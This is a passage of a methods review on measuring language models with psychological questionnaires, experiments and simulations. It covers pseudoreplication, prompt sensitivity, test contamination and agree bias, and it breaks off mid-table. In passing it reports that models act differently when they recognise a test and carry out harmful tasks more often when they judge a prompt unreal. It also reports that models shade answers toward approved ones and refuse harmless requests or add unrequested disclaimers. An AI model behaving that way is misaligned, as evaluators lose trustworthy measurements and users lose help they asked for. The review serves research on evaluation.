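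For a conclusion about language models in general, the unit is the model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes between treating models as a fixed factor and as a random one. Models are a fixed factor if the researcher cares only about the ones tested. If the tested models represent a wider population, they are a random factor, and the differences between them add to the uncertainty.

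### How 900 replies can be worth 20

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the basic mistake as having "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Statisticians call it pseudoreplication. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for its cost, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, discuss in connection with language models:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

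Here n is the number of replies from each model. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in replies that comes from differences between models. It ranges from 0, when all the models have the same average answer, to 1, when each model always repeats its own answer and asking again adds no information.

Suppose a researcher runs 10 models 90 times each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.5 = 45.5, so the 900 replies estimate the average across models about as precisely as 900 / 45.5 ≈ 20 replies from 20 different models. An analyst who treats all 900 as independent will report a standard error almost seven times too small.

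More runs per model would barely help. With 10 runs per model instead of 90, the researcher would have 100 replies, equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and even unlimited runs would be equivalent to no more than 20. Spreading the original 900 runs over 30 models would raise the figure to about 58.

This mistake is hard to notice because it leaves the estimate unchanged and only narrows the interval around it, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. For one measurement in that study, counting every generated text separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models as many as 2,700 biographical profiles and asked them 116 survey questions. After the analysis accounted for the repeated questions and profiles, the large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race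 and age did not.

Dividing by the design effect can still leave errors when a study has few models. Didenko and colleagues cite a common rule that standard corrections need about 50 clusters (here, models). With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gives one 8 to 12 percent of the time. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. Models also share training text, and some derive from the same earlier models, so ten models may amount to fewer than ten independent cases.

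Argyle, Busby and Gubler are more pessimistic in *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the process that produces answers isn't stable across models, or within one model over time, so researchers who use models to study people must justify each use separately. That is a sensible default, though an effect that appears in 30 varied models is surely some evidence about another model.

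### Wording and option order

People's answers also depend on wording, but models can react to changes that people would hardly notice. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this with ten questions from international values surveys. They asked 12 models each question ten times with the same prompt, and again under 30 prompts that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. They then computed a ratio for each model and question:

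noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio divides the sum of two standard deviations, one across repeated runs and one across prompts, by the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. It exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences the researchers wanted to interpret. A friendlier or more combative tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

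The ratio applies to a question asked once with one prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, so a high ratio is a reason to use more wordings and doesn't show that the question is useless. The ratio also depends on which models are compared, because a more varied group would increase the denominator and lower the ratio.

Option order can matter even more. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in a particular position up to 92 percent of the time. Telling the model that the order was random did not remove the bias, but averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt did.

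Researchers should therefore prioritize varying the wording and order over adding repeats. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. The paraphrases must keep the same meaning, though. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, content and answer format constant, because otherwise a researcher might mistake the effect of a change in the question for instability.

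Comparisons between models may be more stable than the models' individual scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible choices. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature could shift scores by more than 20 percent of the scale, but largely preserved the models' order. "Model A gives more traditional answers than model B" was therefore a safer conclusion than any particular score for A.

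### Familiar studies and recognised tests

Language models have normally already read about the experiments they take part in, as psychology students sometimes have. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that the models could recall items, had learned how they are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. *GenPT* (2026) reports strong evidence that models have also been exposed to the pictures in classic projective tests, in which people interpret an ambiguous image.

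A model's knowledge of a study may not affect its answers, so researchers have to test whether it does. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* with several classic experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Asch's participants said which of three lines matched a reference line after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group on about 37 percent of these trials.

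In the "named" prompt, Bose told the model it was taking part in a replication of the Asch experiment, while the "blind" prompt presented the same task as routine. Bose also replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols in half the conditions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B never conformed under the blind prompt. Under the named prompt, it conformed 83.3 percent of the time with lines and 39.2 percent with symbols. In some replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either prompt.

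A researcher who used only the named prompt would have concluded that gpt-oss-120B is far more conformist than people. Psychologists call cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter expects demand characteristics, and the name of a famous study is a very strong cue. But Bose notes that the word "conformity" may just work as an instruction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model recognises a test that nobody has named. Other work Bose cites suggests that such recognition matters, since reasoning models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompt as unreal.

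The obvious remedy is to hide the study's purpose and write new material. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) also recommends fully open models, because researchers can check whether the training data includes the test.

However, new material can change the task. Bose's anchoring experiment tests whether an arbitrary number, the anchor, pulls estimates towards it. The anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities but almost completely determined its estimates of invented ones. Using the anchor may have been reasonable, because it was the only information the model had about an invented commodity, so the result does not necessarily show a bias that familiarity had hidden. A better test would use new situations in which the model could work out an answer without the anchor.

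Models may also refuse to take part. In Bose's experiment on favouring one's own group, the refusal rate differed between conditions, so comparing only the completed answers would be like comparing two groups of people after more had dropped out of one. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their 12 models on the cultural map because those two refused too many questions. Researchers should report refusals in their results.

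### Changing versions and automated scoring

The model may also change during a study. Lin cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 that found substantial differences on several tasks. For this reason, Nguyen and Ahmad recorded when they collected their data. They found no drift when they compared the commercial models' answers with later ones.

Researchers can guard against unannounced model updates by requesting a specific dated version where the company offers one, saving the full prompts and replies, and alternating treatment and control runs. If the runs alternate, an update will affect both groups instead of looking like a treatment effect. Companies also retire old versions, which is another reason to prefer open weights that researchers can keep. Even then, a result about a stored model may be of little use to someone studying its successor.

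Scoring is another source of error. Many studies produce too much text for people to read, so researchers have another model score it. *Hidden Measurement Error* separates errors that shrink with more items, prompts and runs from those that don't, and puts the choice of scoring method in the second group. If the scoring model treats every polite refusal as caution, 10,000 more replies will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

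Using several scoring models may not reveal the problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives the example of models that all reward longer responses, where their agreement makes the scores look more reliable. In an experiment that Didenko and colleagues cite, GPT-4 as a judge reached only 60.9 percent agreement when researchers averaged six repeated judgements. Swapping the order of the candidates raised this to 62.5 percent at the same cost, which is still poor. Researchers therefore need people to score a sample. Lin recommends refining the scoring instructions on one set of human-coded answers and checking them on a separate set, so that the researcher doesn't tune the instructions to the answers used to test them.

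### A robustness audit

The problem is worse in simulations, where one agent's answer becomes another's input. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues argue that the strength of a conclusion should depend on how many reasonable changes to the simulation it survives. They support this with two case studies, each using 30 runs per condition and treating the run as the unit of analysis.

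The first is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told the models to be strategic and maximise their long-term payoff, and presented this persona as prose, a bulleted list or a table.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, changing the persona from prose to a list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same change made a difference of about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. The October follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the changes in cooperation for all four models, in percentage points:

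| Model | Prose to list | Prose to table |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

For GPT-5.2, the table looks as harmless as the prose in one setting. But against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose, which is the full difference between always defecting (5 points) and always cooperating (3 points). Passing a check in one setting therefore did not guarantee passing it in the other.

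The three personas differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The prose version ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. These small differences in emphasis may explain part of the effect. The results of a study that used only one version could still be misleading, because few researchers would have expected such a difference to matter.

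Ye and colleagues also changed the game instructions while keeping the payoffs the same. Describing the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person tended to increase cooperation in GPT-5.2. In the follow-up, the largest effect of the instructions in any model was 19.3 points, so only the persona format had an effect as large as 76 points. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game mostly had small effects.

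The second case study simulated 100 social media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, they could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Interaction between users on the same side made up 46 percent of the total in the least clustered starting network and about 54 percent in the two networks with more clustering. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation, opponents or a mixture changed the strength of the echo chamber, but most interaction stayed within the same side in all three cases.

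Some results changed between the two papers. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, of the two, only the activity rate had a significant effect. Unlike the May analysis, the October analysis paired runs by random seed and corrected for multiple comparisons, which may explain some of the difference. Researchers should replicate an audit before they declare a design choice harmless.

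Ye and colleagues propose auditing at three levels. At the agent level, researchers vary the model, the persona and the memory. At the interaction level, they vary which agents can act, when they can act, and what interventions they face. At the system level, they vary the network and the population. Researchers should also present the same information in different formats. Before looking at the results, they state the claim and what would count as the claim holding up. Afterwards they classify it as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

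If a result depends on a feature of the social situation, the claim should be limited to situations with that feature. An echo chamber that appears only in clustered networks, for example, may be a real finding about clustered networks. A claim can be undermined, however, when the result depends on something that ought to be irrelevant. If agents stop cooperating when someone adds bullet points, the study has shown little about cooperation.

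Auditing every choice would take a lot of resources, so Ye and colleagues suggest starting with those closest to the claimed mechanism and testing several model families. Passing the audit is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that had memorised the textbook result could produce it in every format and make the study look robust.

### Planning the study

Lin's workflow, which first appeared in July 2025, puts these precautions in order. Researchers first decide what kind of claim to make. They then develop and validate the measure, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the results using the right unit, and limit their conclusions to what they tested. The order matters because even a well-designed experiment can't produce reliable results if the measure changes with punctuation.

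Lin's example is a study of "selfhood" in language models. The researcher would first replace this term with the narrower "self-referential response consistency" and check whether the model's answers are stable across sessions and paraphrases. The researcher would then have the model read a story that emphasises either the individual or the group. If the answers changed, the researcher could conclude that the story shifted how the model described itself under those conditions, but could not conclude anything about whether it has a self.

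Lin also recommends registering the plan in advance, once for the measure and again for the experiment. This matters more than usual because trying another prompt takes almost no effort. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher tests it with 20 independent sets of data at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result, so readers need to know about all 20 tests.

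### What is easier with AI subjects

Researchers can routinely use some study designs with models that are impossible with people. If a model has no stored notes, a new conversation resets it, so researchers don't have to compare different participants or worry about what carries over from one condition to the next. They can give the same model a persuasive article, start again without it, and repeat both conditions as often as they like.

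They can also test every combination of several factors. Bose crossed two kinds of prompt with two kinds of content and three personas, and ran all 12 combinations with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items each. With people, this would take a large sample or a lot of time. Bose found that naming the Asch experiment had a much larger effect with lines than with symbols. Separate tests of each factor might have missed this difference.

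An AI model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, a setting that should remove random choice. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times on one input at this setting and got 80 different outputs. The outputs varied because the calculations depended slightly on which other requests the computer was processing. Special software made all 1,000 outputs identical. But a model that always gives the same answer to one prompt may still change it when someone rewords the question.

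With open weights, researchers can also disable a component of the model, or copy internal activity from one run into another, and see whether the answer changes. This can help test explanations that answers alone cannot separate, such as whether the model worked something out or relied on a familiar phrase. These methods still need validation. Didenko and colleagues cite a study that compared how much weight a model seemed to give a value internally with the model's own ratings of matching actions. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.3, and some were negative, so at least one of the two was a poor measure of what the model valued.

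## Questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have questioned language models on topics such as moral values and well-being, but they have mostly used personality tests. These usually measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Attitude scales work in much the same way, so problems with one tend to affect the other.

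### From a statement to a score

A researcher puts a questionnaire item, such as "I am the life of the party", in a prompt with an instruction and the answer options, often a five-point Likert scale. Chatbots may reply with a paragraph or a disclaimer, so the researcher usually asks for a single number. The researcher then records this number or, if the model's probabilities are available, takes the answer with the highest probability.

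Researchers usually give a language model each item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones, whereas people normally see the whole questionnaire. They repeat the items over several runs, reverse-score the reverse-worded ones and average the results.

Psychologists use factor analysis, which examines how answers to different items vary together across many respondents, to check whether the items measure the intended traits. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic, but they are not much more or less likely to call themselves tidy. The items of a good Big Five questionnaire should therefore fall into five groups.

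Factor analysis needs respondents whose answers differ, and repeated runs of one model may not differ enough. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three temperatures and got no variation on most items (*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, 2023). Researchers therefore either use many models as respondents, which can show how models differ from each other, or have one model play many personas, which shows how well it keeps up different characters.

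A model might answer 4 ("agree") to all ten items on a five-point extraversion scale, five of which are reverse-worded. After reverse scoring, its average would be (5 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 3, like an average person's, even though it agreed both that it is outgoing and that it is shy.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two things that the average mixes together. Let F be the average raw answer to the forward items, R the average raw answer to the reversed items, and m the midpoint of the scale:

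trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

The model in the example has F = 4 and R = 4, so its trait estimate is 3 and its bias is 1. A fairly outgoing person who answers 4 to the forward items and 2 to the reversed ones has a trait estimate of 4 and no bias. If the researcher had used only the forward items, the model would have scored 4 and looked outgoing. With only the reversed items, it would have scored 2 and looked shy.

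### Evidence that the scales can work

The most detailed case for personality tests comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models: versions of Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Each model took two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of things related to personality in people, such as aggression and creativity.

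To get variation, the researchers combined 50 short biographies (with lines such as "I like to remodel homes"), five wordings of the instruction and five ways of presenting the answers. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They used the same combinations for every test, so they could check whether a respondent who scored as extraverted on one questionnaire also did so on the other.

Training strongly affected how closely scores on the two questionnaires agreed. The scores were essentially unrelated in the base versions of Llama 2, which had learned only to predict text. The average correlation was 0.82 in the largest chat version, and 0.90 in GPT-4o and the largest instruction-trained PaLM. The better models also reproduced relationships found in people. For example, more agreeable personas were less aggressive, and conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement in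 the largest PaLM model.

This is good evidence that a model can keep a character consistent across separate conversations. It is weaker evidence about the model's default character, because every prompt told the model to match a description. A phrase in the prompt that made a model's answers more flattering would also affect both questionnaires and raise the correlation between them. The researchers therefore checked whether each trait correlated more strongly with the same trait on the other questionnaire than with different traits, by at least 0.40 on average. Only five of the 18 models met that threshold. The later journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", which seems about right.

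The MMPI, a clinical questionnaire, provides similar evidence. *MindShift* (2025) prompted Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models to show particular traits, and the scores of the large instruction-trained models moved in the expected direction at least 95 percent of the time. The MMPI's built-in scale for detecting inconsistent answers flagged some of the models' profiles as untrustworthy. This check is useful, but a score that moves when a prompt asks for a trait mostly shows that the model understood the prompt and the items.

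*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire closer to an attitude scale. It was based on the Technology Acceptance Model, which holds that people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Thirteen statements about Amazon and its product recommendations measured perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use and intention to buy. The study compared answers from 248 people with 500 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old. The models' answers generally met the usual criteria for validity, except that Llama 2's were not consistent enough.

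The design made consistency easy. Each run began with a random answer to a random question, and the model answered the remaining questions with all the earlier answers in its context window. A model that starts with a 6 may keep giving 6s. Every statement was favourable to Amazon or its recommendations, so there were no reverse-worded items to reveal such repetition.

The models also differed from people in a way that the validity criteria did not capture. Among people, ease of use predicted intention to buy more strongly than usefulness did (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22). In all four models, usefulness was the stronger predictor, with GPT-4o at 0.30 for ease and 0.46 for usefulness. Li and colleagues count this as agreement with the human results because all the coefficients were positive and statistically significant. But a shop that relied on GPT-4o to decide what to improve would have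 wrongly chosen usefulness over ease of use.

### Models that agree with opposites

Sühr and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with more than a million people who had taken a 50-item Big Five test online. They measured *agree bias*, the average score on forward items minus the average on reversed items after reverse scoring. A model that always answers 4 would average 4 on forward items and 2 on reversed items, so its agree bias would be 2. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 had 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89 percent of people. Sühr and colleagues' later argument against using human tests on AI rests partly on this work.

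Sühr and colleagues then gave each model 100 personas and a 60-item questionnaire. None of the models produced the five clean groups of items found in people. They also used confirmatory factor analysis to measure how well the answers fit a grouping of items specified in advance. On one common index, a value of 0.95 or more is acceptable. When each trait was divided into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers intended, people scored 0.90, slightly below that threshold, and the best model scored 0.61.

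These are 2023 models, and newer ones might do better. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, the same 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They assigned no personas and treated each model as a single respondent.

If respondents differ mainly in a trait, those who agree more with the forward items should agree less with the reversed ones. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two sets of raw answers was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues convert this correlation, ρ, into the share of the systematic differences between respondents that comes from bias:

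bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

This gives 9 percent for people and 84 percent for models. Across the five traits, the share was 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models.

A high share does not necessarily mean that the questionnaire is bad. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm, the models would have few real differences in neuroticism, and bias would dominate even on a perfect test. But the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which is not what we would expect if training had made them all equally calm and agreeable.

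The bias also went both ways, with some models tending to agree with everything and others to disagree. Acquiescence therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Meyer and colleagues do not know what else causes the bias. Across the tests, bias averaged 0.23 in the ten proprietary models and 0.48 in the open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

Meyer and colleagues' results are compatible with the favourable results that Serapio-García and colleagues got from the same questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts to assign different personalities, and the better models acted them out. When the prompt assigns no personality, most of the differences between models seem to come from how they use the answer scale.

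### Why consistent answers can mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely its items go together. A value above 0.70 usually counts as acceptable. In its standardised form,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Alpha depends on the average correlation, so it can be high even when the pattern of correlations is wrong.

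Suppose a scale has six items in two groups of three. Items in the same group correlate 0.9 and items in different groups correlate 0.3. There are six pairs within groups and nine between them, so the average correlation is r̄ = (6 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.3) / 15 = 0.54, and alpha is 3.24 / 3.70 ≈ 0.88. The scale measures two things, even though its alpha is very good by the usual standard. Factor analysis would find the two groups because it uses the whole pattern of correlations.

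The 2023 study had similar results. Llama 2's alpha averaged as high as 0.94, compared with 0.87 for humans, but a factor model with one factor per trait scored only 0.49 on the fit index. The reliability calculation assumes that the factor model is roughly right, so Sühr and colleagues conclude that these alphas cannot count as evidence of reliability.

A tendency to agree or disagree can also produce a high alpha by itself if all the items are worded in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues tested this with 29 measures of personality and risk-taking. On measures with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. When about half the items were reversed, the average correlation between items fell to around zero. The share of reversed items correlated with the models' apparent consistency at −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. GPT-4o's alphas of 0.91 to 0.96 on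 the Amazon questionnaire, which had no reversed items, are therefore weak evidence that it had a view of the recommendations.

Tasks that measure choices instead of opinions have the same problem. In a gambling task where option B is always the riskier one, a model that tends to answer B will look like a risk-taker. Researchers need to label the risky option A half the time, just as they need to reverse half the items on a questionnaire.

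### Scales for sexism, racism and morality

Researchers who measure prejudice in a model usually want to know whether it will treat people unfairly. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. The models included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers put each item in its own prompt and ran everything with five random seeds.

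They measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same after a small change to the prompt. Averaging their results over the 17 models gives:

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewording the item | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Reversing the order of the answers | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Ending the prompt with "?" instead of ":" | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Models often change their answers when an item is reworded, but so do people, and most of the models fell within the range of a comparison group of 144 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options is more worrying, because it has little effect on people. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism scale when the options were reversed.

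Some answers may have changed by chance, since the models sampled their answers. On the racism scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 70 percent of its answers after rewording, 70 percent after reversal and 64 percent after the change in punctuation. Because three different edits had nearly the same effect, the model may have been answering at random about a third of the time. Asking it the identical question twice would help show whether its answers changed because of the edits or by chance.

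Scores on related scales correlated roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that scored higher on valuing authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that scored higher on valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Jung and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the expected relationships, but it is fairly weak, because with 17 models a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

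The researchers then compared the scores with how the models handled ordinary requests. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypical words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to otherwise identical Black and white users. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas. If the questionnaires worked, models with higher scores should have shown more of the matching behaviour.

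Jung and colleagues describe the correlations between how models answered and how they behaved as weak to strong and negative for sexism and racism, so the models with the least prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models compared. One praised a woman's "warm and generous spirit".

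Model size may partly explain the negative result for racism. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users rose steadily from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest. The smallest Gemma model showed almost no gap, perhaps because it contained too little information about American cities to steer anyone. Larger models contain more information about neighbourhoods, and they may also be better at identifying the acceptable answer to a racism questionnaire. Comparing models of similar ability would test this explanation. Until then, a company should not use a low score on the racism scale as evidence that its model will treat users fairly.

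### Giving the approved answer

Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would be a form of *social-desirability bias*, the tendency of respondents to give answers that make them look good.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, detected this bias by giving models a 100-item Big Five test in batches of different sizes, with a fresh conversation for each batch. A single item gives little indication that it comes from a personality test, but 20 items make this obvious. As the batches grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human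 standard deviations.

Other explanations are possible, since a longer prompt differs in more than one way. The researchers therefore told GPT-4 it was taking a Big Five survey and gave it only one item. Its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 also identified five random items as coming from a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Recognition of the test is therefore a likely cause.

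Reversing half the items does not solve this problem. A respondent trying to look calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", so the answers are consistent and count as a trait rather than bias in Meyer and colleagues' equations. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-worded every item, GPT-4's shift shrank but was still 0.54 standard deviations.

It isn't clear which of GPT-4's scores is right. Its single-item scores were fairly close to the midpoint, which might mean only that it was noncommittal. And if a developer has trained an assistant to be considerate, a high agreeableness score could be accurate. The experiment shows that the score depends on how many questions the researcher asks at once, which is reason enough not to compare scores from studies that used different batch sizes.

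### Better questions

*Forced choice* makes it harder to give the approved answer. The respondent picks the more accurate of two equally flattering statements, such as "I keep my promises" and "I have a vivid imagination", instead of rating each one separately. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a test of 30 such pairs. They gave nine models 50 personas with known Big Five profiles to avoid the question of what a model's true score is. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

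The instruction to impress had a consistently large effect on ordinary ratings. The effect was much smaller with the matched pairs, and the scores still largely recovered the profiles the researchers had assigned. The balance between reducing the effect and recovering the profiles varied from model to model. A model told to fake may behave differently from one that gives approved answers unprompted.

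Forced choice needs careful scoring. If a researcher awards one point for each chosen statement, every respondent gets 30 points in total, so a high score on one trait forces a low score on another. A persona that is high on every trait can get the same scores as one that is low on every trait. Okada and colleagues instead estimate how well each statement fits the respondent, μ, and model the choice as depending on the difference:

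η = (μ_right − μ_left) / √2

The larger η is, the more strongly the respondent favours the statement on the right. The formula also shows why the two statements in each pair must be equally flattering. If they are, the wish to look good adds the same amount to both and cancels out. Otherwise, some of the bias remains. Forced choice does not remove a preference for the left or right option, so researchers should also swap the sides.

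*Vignettes* are questions about a specific situation instead of an abstract statement. Jung and colleagues describe a study by Nunes and co-authors that compared a moral-values questionnaire with moral vignettes on Claude 2.1 and GPT-4. Results from the questionnaire and the vignettes agreed reasonably well, although reliability was low. But the vignettes also had a fixed set of answers, so the agreement doesn't show that either would predict the advice a model gives to a user.

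Researchers can also write items specifically for models. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) found that models refused to answer nearly half the questions on personality tests made for people. The researchers used GPT-4 and a database of common-sense knowledge to expand 71 items from human tests into a set 225 times as large, with multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. These questions ask what to do in a situation rather than what the model is like, so a model can answer them without claiming to do things people do, such as going to parties. But the traits still come from human psychology, so Sühr and colleagues' objection to using them for models still applies.

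Each remedy deals with a different problem, so a researcher may need several. Matched pairs make a model less likely to choose an answer because it is the approved one, and situations avoid asking a model about a life it doesn't have. If a model tends to use one end of the scale, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer labels on half of the items, which is less work than rewriting the items. Nobody has tested this yet, and reversing the labels on every item did not help.

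## Comparing what models say with what they do

A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants to know what the agent will do with them. Watching agents at work is slow and sometimes risky, while a questionnaire takes minutes, so it would be useful if an agent's answers predicted its behavior. Researchers have to measure both to find out whether they do.

People don't always act as they say they will either. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, put the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour at 0.41 for behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, found higher correlations when the attitude question was as specific as the behaviour. Broad personality traits are weaker predictors, and their correlations with a particular behaviour rarely exceed 0.20, according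 to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). A low correlation between what models say and what they do therefore doesn't always mean that they differ from people.

Early comparisons of what models say with what they do mostly used human traits. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested whether models' self-reported traits correlated with their behavior in the direction expected from people. In small and mid-sized models, they did so about as often as expected by chance, and in the largest models only sporadically. Jung and colleagues' tests of prejudice predicted behavior no better. But these failures are ambiguous, because human traits might be the wrong ones for describing how models differ.

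### A questionnaire written for models

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. In 240 of the items, the model rated statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" from 1 to 5. About half of these statements were reverse-worded. The other 60 items described a situation and offered four responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

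Contreras used factor analysis to let the answers determine the traits. Five factors emerged from the rated statements, and 100 items fitted them well enough to keep:

- *Responsiveness*: adapting to the user, with structure and enthusiasm.
- *Deference*: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- *Guardedness*: refusing ambiguous requests and signalling caution.
- *Boldness*: being original, confident and opinionated.
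- *Verbosity*: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue.

The factors were nearly the same in the first 15 runs as in the last 15. On an index where 1 means identical factors, all five scored at least 0.957. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so the match shows that the answers are stable, but it doesn't show that new models would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the index for verbosity fell to 0.611.

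To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor, that allowed the relevant behaviour without demanding it. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, gives a bold model the chance to be opinionated. Each model answered each request five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on all five factors, giving 906 ratings. Three of the models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also acted as judges. Each judge scored the full set of replies apart from those by its own developer's models.

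Each model then had a self-report score, a score from people and a score from the judges on every factor. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
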